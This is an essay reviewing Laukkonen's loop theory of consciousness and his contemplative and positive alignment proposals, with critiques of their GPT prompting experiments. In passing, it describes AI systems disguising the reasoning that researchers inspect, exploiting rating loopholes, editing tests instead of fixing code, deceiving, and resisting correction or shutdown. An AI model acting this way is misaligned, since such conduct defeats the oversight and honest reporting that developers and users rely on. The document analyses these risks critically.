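If meditation can remove thoughts, the sense of self and finally awareness, a theory of consciousness should explain what stops when awareness does. In *A beautiful loop* (2025), Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria propose three conditions for consciousness. Laukkonen and Chandaria wanted a theory that covered the full range of experience, including what they had experienced in meditation, and developed it during the month of joint work that nearly ended in failure. Friston helped them express it mathematically. The title plays on Douglas Hofstadter's *I Am a Strange Loop*, which Laukkonen read towards the end of his undergraduate degree.

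The first condition is a unified model of reality. A woman waking in her bedroom experiences a room with herself in it, rather than separate streams of light, sound and touch. This model determines what she can know and act on.

The second condition is that interpretations compete to enter the model. Suppose she sees a dark shape by the door. A person standing there would produce that shape 60% of the time, and a coat on a hook 40%. But she knows the door is locked and that she hung up her coat, so she already thinks a coat is 95% likely and a person 5%. Multiplying the figures gives 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the coat and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the person. The coat's share of the total is 0.38 / 0.41, or about 93%, so she sees a coat. The theory's term for this process is *Bayesian binding*. An interpretation becomes conscious if it is precise enough and fits the rest of the model.

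These conditions concern what a person is conscious of, and the third is meant to explain why she is aware of it at all. In the theory, the model feeds back into the levels of the hierarchy that produced it, so it contains the knowledge that it exists. This property, called *epistemic depth*, is distinct from self-consciousness. Someone absorbed in music could stop thinking about herself entirely while her brain's model still registered its own existence.

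To describe this feedback mathematically, they add a *hyper-model*. An ordinary level of the hierarchy estimates something about the body or the world, such as whether the shape is a coat, while the hyper-model tracks and adjusts the precisions at every level at once. When the woman turns off the light, for example, it might give vision less precision and touch and memory more throughout the hierarchy. It therefore represents how the whole system is currently forming its picture of reality.

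Laukkonen thinks a global process of this kind helps explain how awareness can continue through drastic changes in what a person is aware of. Someone on a psychedelic may find her picture of reality radically altered and still be aware of the change. But he thinks that in cessation, the sharing of information that sustains the loop breaks down.

### Does the loop explain consciousness?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy have described predictive processing as a theory *for* consciousness research rather than *of* consciousness. It may explain processes within consciousness, such as perception and attention, without explaining why there is any experience at all. Laukkonen agrees that the framework had not yet explained this, and proposes the loop as a possible explanation.

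It is not clear that the loop explains consciousness. A weather service might track the reliability of all its forecasting models and adjust how much it relies on each, but few people would call it conscious. Laukkonen and his co-authors could answer that the service lacks a unified model of reality or that its feedback isn't global enough. They would still need to explain why adding these features produces experience rather than just a better forecast.

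In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Laukkonen and Seth, suggest a way to make progress without answering that question. They separate the *hard problem* of what consciousness is from the *mapping problem* of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. The loop theory is more plausible as an answer to the mapping problem, because it would then only have to predict when consciousness occurs and what it is like.

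Another objection applies to any theory that explains consciousness through computation. Alexander Lerchner argues that computation depends on an observer who decides what physical states mean. The same changing voltage could represent Beethoven's Fifth or stock prices, so he concludes that computation can't be what makes a system conscious. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) respond that only the labels depend on an observer. A voltage that opens a gate in a circuit does so whatever anyone calls it. They use the loop theory as a test case without judging whether it is correct. If they are right, the theory must identify a loop by its causal effects in the brain, not just by a mathematical description that happens to fit brain activity.

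When Eaton raised the problem of testing the theory, Laukkonen replied that each of its three conditions can be falsified, though he conceded that the loop is the hardest to test. He proposes matching detailed reports of experience with brain recordings and checking both against the computational model. His main evidence for the loop is that communication between brain regions breaks down in cessation and under anaesthesia.

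However, rival theories make the same prediction. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole. On either theory, poor communication between brain regions should reduce consciousness, whether or not the brain has a hyper-model. Laukkonen has also questioned synchrony as a measure. The BatGap host told him that older research on Transcendental Meditation linked deep meditation to more synchrony. Laukkonen replied that the practices differ and that, in newer research, such measures only weakly predict the meditative state.

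A more decisive experiment would disrupt the brain's control of precision while leaving communication between regions intact. The loop theory predicts that awareness would fade, while the other two theories give no obvious reason to expect this. Laukkonen has suggested using magnetic or electrical stimulation to alter the loops, but researchers would first need to know what the hyper-model looks like in the brain. He told Eaton that he and his co-authors had concentrated on the computational theory and only started to work out how the brain might implement it.

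## How he turned to AI alignment, and what he proposes

In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues propose giving AI systems the qualities that Buddhist meditators try to develop in themselves. They first released the paper in April 2025 as *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. Superalignment is the problem of aligning AI far more capable than people. By August they had changed the title and were reporting two experiments with language models.

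They argue that contemplative traditions have worked for millennia on a human version of the alignment problem, which is how to make intelligent beings with their own desires contented and kind. Neuroscientists have more recently studied how this training changes the mind, and they propose building the same mechanisms into machines as the next step. The paper reuses much of Laukkonen's own neuroscience. It treats Buddhist ideas as settings in a predictive model, as he and Slagter did in their account of meditation.

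His co-authors included Jonathan Gold, from Princeton's religion department, and Jakob Hohwy. Fionn Inglis, the second author, also helps run Wisdom & AI, a network that brought 30 AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners to a London meditation centre. According to *Emptiness and Emerging AI*, they discussed whether Buddhist views of interdependence, emptiness and consciousness could make AI safer. Several of the paper's authors belong to the network, so its interest in their work is not an independent endorsement.

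### Why rules might not be enough

Laukkonen and colleagues begin by arguing that people can't reliably control an AI much smarter than they are, any more than a chess novice can outmanoeuvre a grandmaster. They suggest how each of the main safety methods could fail. A model may learn to disguise the reasoning that researchers inspect. Training a model on human ratings may teach it to exploit loopholes in the rating process. Fixed rules break down in situations nobody foresaw, and a model that infers values from people's behaviour can misread the context.

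They conclude that good behaviour has to come from the system's own understanding of reality, which they call a wise world model. Their example is a climber so determined to reach the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured one. They argue that he would not dismiss the other person's suffering so easily if he were fully present to it.

The comparison with chess leaves out the help people could get. A novice can beat a grandmaster by using a chess program, and developers can use AI systems they trust to monitor ones they don't. The case for abandoning external control depends on whether such monitors will remain strong and trustworthy enough, which nobody knows.

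Another problem with the conclusion is that developers would have to train the understanding into the AI using ratings, rewards or written principles, which can fail in the ways just described. A model might learn to write about compassion because its raters like it. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of superficial compliance and recommend vigilant auditing, which is a form of external control.

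### The four principles

*Mindfulness* would make an AI monitor its own processes. The paper describes a model with three levels. The first perceives, the second directs attention, and the third tracks where attention has gone. The upper two each adjust the precision of the level below. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to fix some software until it passes a set of tests, and the AI starts looking for ways to edit the tests. A mindful system would notice that it was trying to pass the tests instead of fixing the software.

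*Emptiness* would stop it from treating any goal or belief as final. Laukkonen and colleagues express this by adding a number, α, to the usual rule for updating beliefs:

new belief ∝ fit to the evidence × (prior belief)^α

Suppose an AI puts the odds at 9 to 1 that its user wants it to continue a task. The user then sends a message that is three times as likely if they want it to stop. When α is 1, the ordinary case, the odds fall to 3 to 1. When α is 0.5, the prior odds shrink to the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the message lowers them to 1 to 1, which gives the AI a good reason to ask the user.

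They would prefer an AI to reach this attitude by itself, since a setting imposed from outside might not last. One route is a belief in impermanence. A system that expects the world to keep changing should give old beliefs less weight and learn faster from new evidence.

*Non-duality* extends emptiness to the boundary between self and other. The AI would still know which actions were its own, but it would not treat its welfare as separate from everyone else's. The paper suggests training language models further so that their internal activity is more similar when they process statements about themselves and about others. Carauleanu and colleagues found in 2024 that this training reduced deception.

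*Boundless care* is impartial concern for all beings. Laukkonen and colleagues propose giving high precision to signs of distress, so that the AI treats others' suffering as an error to correct. But high precision alone would only make the AI good at detecting distress, an ability that could also be used to exploit people. In active inference, expectations drive action, so the AI would also need a strong expectation that people are well in order to act on their distress.

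The most ambitious way to introduce the principles is to build a new kind of AI around active inference, though Laukkonen and his co-authors accept that the field may not be ready. A quicker option is to give an existing model a "wisdom charter" and train it to criticise and revise its answers to fit it. Developers could also reward the model for reasoning that questions rigid assumptions or takes other people's interests into account. The experiments tested the simpler method of adding contemplative instructions to a prompt.

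### What the experiments tested

The first experiment used AILuminate, a benchmark of requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The researchers gave these requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o either unchanged or with one of six contemplative prompts. Four of the prompts each covered one principle, one asked the model to relax its prior assumptions, and one combined the principles. Another language model scored the answers on seven criteria. Most of the prompts improved safety scores, and the paper reports an effect size of d = 0.96.

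This is a large improvement, but the comparison was with answers given without any added prompt. Any instruction to think carefully about the consequences might have worked as well. The scoring model may also have given higher scores to answers that sounded compassionate. A fairer comparison would include secular ethical advice of the same length.

The second experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played ten-round games, with 50 simulations, against opponents that always cooperated, sometimes cooperated or always defected. Without a contemplative prompt, it cooperated fully only with the opponent that always cooperated. Most of the prompts made it cooperate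 much more, even with constant defectors. The prompts based on boundless care and non-duality had especially strong effects.

The reported effect, d = 7 or more, shows that the prompts changed this model's behaviour consistently, but it can't be compared with effects in psychology, where one that large would be extraordinary. The measure d divides the change in the average by the typical variation. In studies of people, that variation reflects differences between individuals, but here it reflects how much one model changes its play when it gets the same instructions again, which may be very little. For example, if cooperation rose from 20% to 90% and typically varied by 10 percentage points from game to game, d would be 70/10, or 7.

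Laukkonen and colleagues also found that most of the prompts raised the two players' combined score, and concluded that the prompts encouraged cooperation without making the model naive. But against a player who always defects, the combined score rises whenever the model cooperates more, even though this would make an AI easy to exploit. With the usual payoffs, ten rounds of mutual defection give each player 10 points, or 20 in total. If the model cooperates in every round, the total rises to 50, but the defector gets all of it.

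It is also unclear whether the Buddhist content mattered in this game. Phelps (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 would play the repeated game according to an assigned role, such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a ruthless equities trader. Adding the philanthropist prompt to Laukkonen's experiment would show whether contemplative prompts do more than an ordinary request to be generous.

Even a clear advantage over that prompt would not show that the model had acquired a lasting disposition. A prompt does not change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the old behaviour returns when the prompt is removed. Further training does change the weights, and it favours whatever behaviour is rewarded. If a company trained a cooperative model to win contracts, and deception won more of them, that training would tend to make the model less cooperative.

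In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on the narrow task of inserting malicious code could make it misbehave much more widely. Laukkonen and colleagues cite this finding and hope that the effects of training in helpfulness could spread in the same way. But the finding also suggests that a little harmful training could undo a good disposition.

A more capable model may understand contemplative ideas better, as the authors hope, but it may also be better at recognizing when defecting would benefit it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. They also cite research in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Results from GPT-4.1 nano are therefore a poor guide to how the best current models would behave.

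Laukkonen and colleagues call the experiments pilots and want to move beyond prompting. A good next step would be to train the principles into models of several sizes, then train those models again on tasks that reward selfishness. If the models still cooperated without being prompted to, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting disposition.

### Positive alignment

*Positive Alignment*, published in May 2026, relies less on Buddhism and on the claim that control will fail. Seven of its 16 authors work at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, though this does not commit the companies to the proposal. Four authors, including Laukkonen, list Oxford's Flourishing Intelligence Program among their affiliations.

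Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI alignment with twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness until positive psychologists began to study what makes life go well. They call work that prevents harm "negative alignment" and credit it with successes such as raising the rate at which models refuse harmful requests from almost zero to over 97%. Positive alignment would add the aim of helping people and the natural world flourish.

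They explain the difference using attractors, the states that a system tends to settle into, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Negative attractors are failures such as manipulation or sycophancy, where a model flatters people or agrees with them too readily. Safety rules keep the system away from these failures, but still allow a wide range of behaviour that isn't dangerous but doesn't do people much good either. A positive attractor would draw the system towards behaviour that helps people.

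For example, a student might ask a chatbot to write her essay. Writing it breaks no obvious safety rule, but if she wants to become a better writer, it would help more to question her argument and let her revise it. Laukkonen and his co-authors suggest that a model inclined to help in this way would also be less likely to flatter her, so developers wouldn't have to fix each fault separately.

So far the support for this is mainly an analogy with people, in whom positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms. Researchers could test it in AI by demanding flattery from a model for several messages and then stopping. If helpful behaviour is an attractor, and not just where the model starts, the model should return to it instead of continuing to flatter.

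An AI that promotes flourishing could easily become paternalistic by steering people towards its developer's idea of a good life. The main proposed safeguard is to let users and communities choose the goals. The student could ask for a demanding tutor, and someone else could choose a system that simply follows instructions. The proposal also includes many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single company or institution decides what flourishing means.

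Choice does not remove the problem entirely. The student may choose a demanding tutor in September but ask for a finished essay the night before the deadline, and the system has to decide which request reflects what she really wants. Many users will also keep the default settings, so developers will still have a lot of influence. The authors reject the idea that a system should satisfy every preference, but then someone has to decide which preferences to refuse.

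The new paper's most important change from 2025 is that it presents positive alignment as a complement to safety work. The 2025 paper also invited contributions from other traditions, but its four principles were Buddhist. The new paper leaves the definition of flourishing open. Laukkonen took a similar view of religion in his Buddha at the Gas Pump interview that June, describing the great traditions as different "flourishing attractors" that people can learn to move between. His pluralism extends the idea of emptiness, since he argued that no brain can hold a complete model of the universe and that it is therefore wise to hold any model flexibly.

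### Whether a wise AI must be conscious

Contemplative training was developed by and for conscious beings, so an AI without experiences might be unable to understand it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer can manipulate symbols without understanding them. In the 2025 paper, Laukkonen and colleagues reply that functional equivalents, such as flexible priors, could still improve an AI's behaviour, and that it might act in an enlightened way without experiencing anything.

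Elsewhere in the paper, they give consciousness a larger role. They suggest that a global model like the one in Laukkonen's loop theory could help an AI detect misalignment throughout the system. They also speculate that the AI might come to value consciousness itself, because good experiences are good in their own right. In a footnote, they add that this may indirectly imply that only an AI with experiences could be truly aligned. That implication is hard to reconcile with the reply to Searle, unless functional equivalents are only a partial solution.

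They also leave open whether a machine could have a mind like ours, since mental functions may depend on living bodies. If it could, a conscious AI that felt other people's suffering as its own might suffer a great deal, and developers would have to consider its welfare as well as its behaviour.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) lists the moral status of unfamiliar minds among the issues its programme must address. Laukkonen said on Buddha at the Gas Pump that consciousness depends on causes and conditions like everything else, and that science points in this direction without proving it. His view allows for a conscious AI but doesn't specify which conditions a machine would have to meet.

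### Could a wise AI still do harm?

An AI could understand that everything is connected and still not care. A farmer knows that his living depends on his cattle, but he sends them to slaughter. Laukkonen and colleagues call this danger "cold wisdom". They accept that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to produce good motives, so they add boundless care. But they had argued that morality could emerge from an accurate view of reality, and if developers have to add care separately, they are again choosing the AI's values.

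Their best reply comes from Buddhist teaching, in which wisdom and compassion complete each other, so an AI that lacks compassion hasn't fully understood. This argument is circular unless researchers can measure understanding without looking at how kindly the AI behaves. Evidence from people is also limited. The authors say few studies have directly measured whether non-dual insights make people more helpful, and Laukkonen accepts that people with profound meditative experiences can still behave badly. The non-duality prompt did increase cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a model trained on Buddhist texts may simply have learned to associate talk of oneness with kindness.

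Holding goals lightly could also weaken commitments that keep people safe, because lowering α makes an AI easier to deceive as well as more responsive to its user. Suppose an AI puts the odds at 81 to 1 that a request for help with a toxin is malicious. The user then offers a cover story that is nine times more likely if the request is innocent. With α at 1, the odds are still 9 to 1 that the request is malicious, and the AI should refuse. With α at 0.5, the prior odds shrink to 9 to 1, and the story reduces them to 1 to 1.

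Care has the same weakness. If the AI expects people to be well but holds that expectation too lightly, it may respond to signs of distress by lowering the expectation instead of helping. The natural solution is to use a low α for ordinary plans and a high one for care and safety. The paper's mathematics allows this, since a system could learn how firmly to hold each belief. But some values would then be close to absolute, and developers would have to choose them and make sure later learning didn't loosen them.

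A good argument on the other side is that an AI with doubts about its own goals has less reason to resist when people correct it or switch it off. Getting AI not to resist is one of the main things safety researchers want. But the AI might be just as doubtful that it should accept correction.

The remaining objection comes from Laukkonen's own research. He and his co-authors expect an AI's insight into emptiness to be "self-reinforcing", and so to last as the system becomes more capable. But a false belief can also reinforce itself. In his experiments on false insight, people felt almost as strongly about their wrong answers as about their right ones. An AI might become as attached to a mistaken idea of wisdom as to a correct one, and greater intelligence could make it better at defending the mistake.

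Laukkonen and his co-authors could reply that they mean reinforcement by evidence. An AI that believes in impermanence will keep seeing things change, and it can treat even this belief as provisional. They also argue that an AI able to monitor its own thinking could investigate whether its insights are true. The first reply works only where the world really is changing. In a stable environment, a good learner should hold its old beliefs more firmly. A self-monitoring AI that checks an insight against the same faulty model that produced it may well approve it. People catch many of their false insights by testing them against something outside their own minds, and an AI would need outside checks too.
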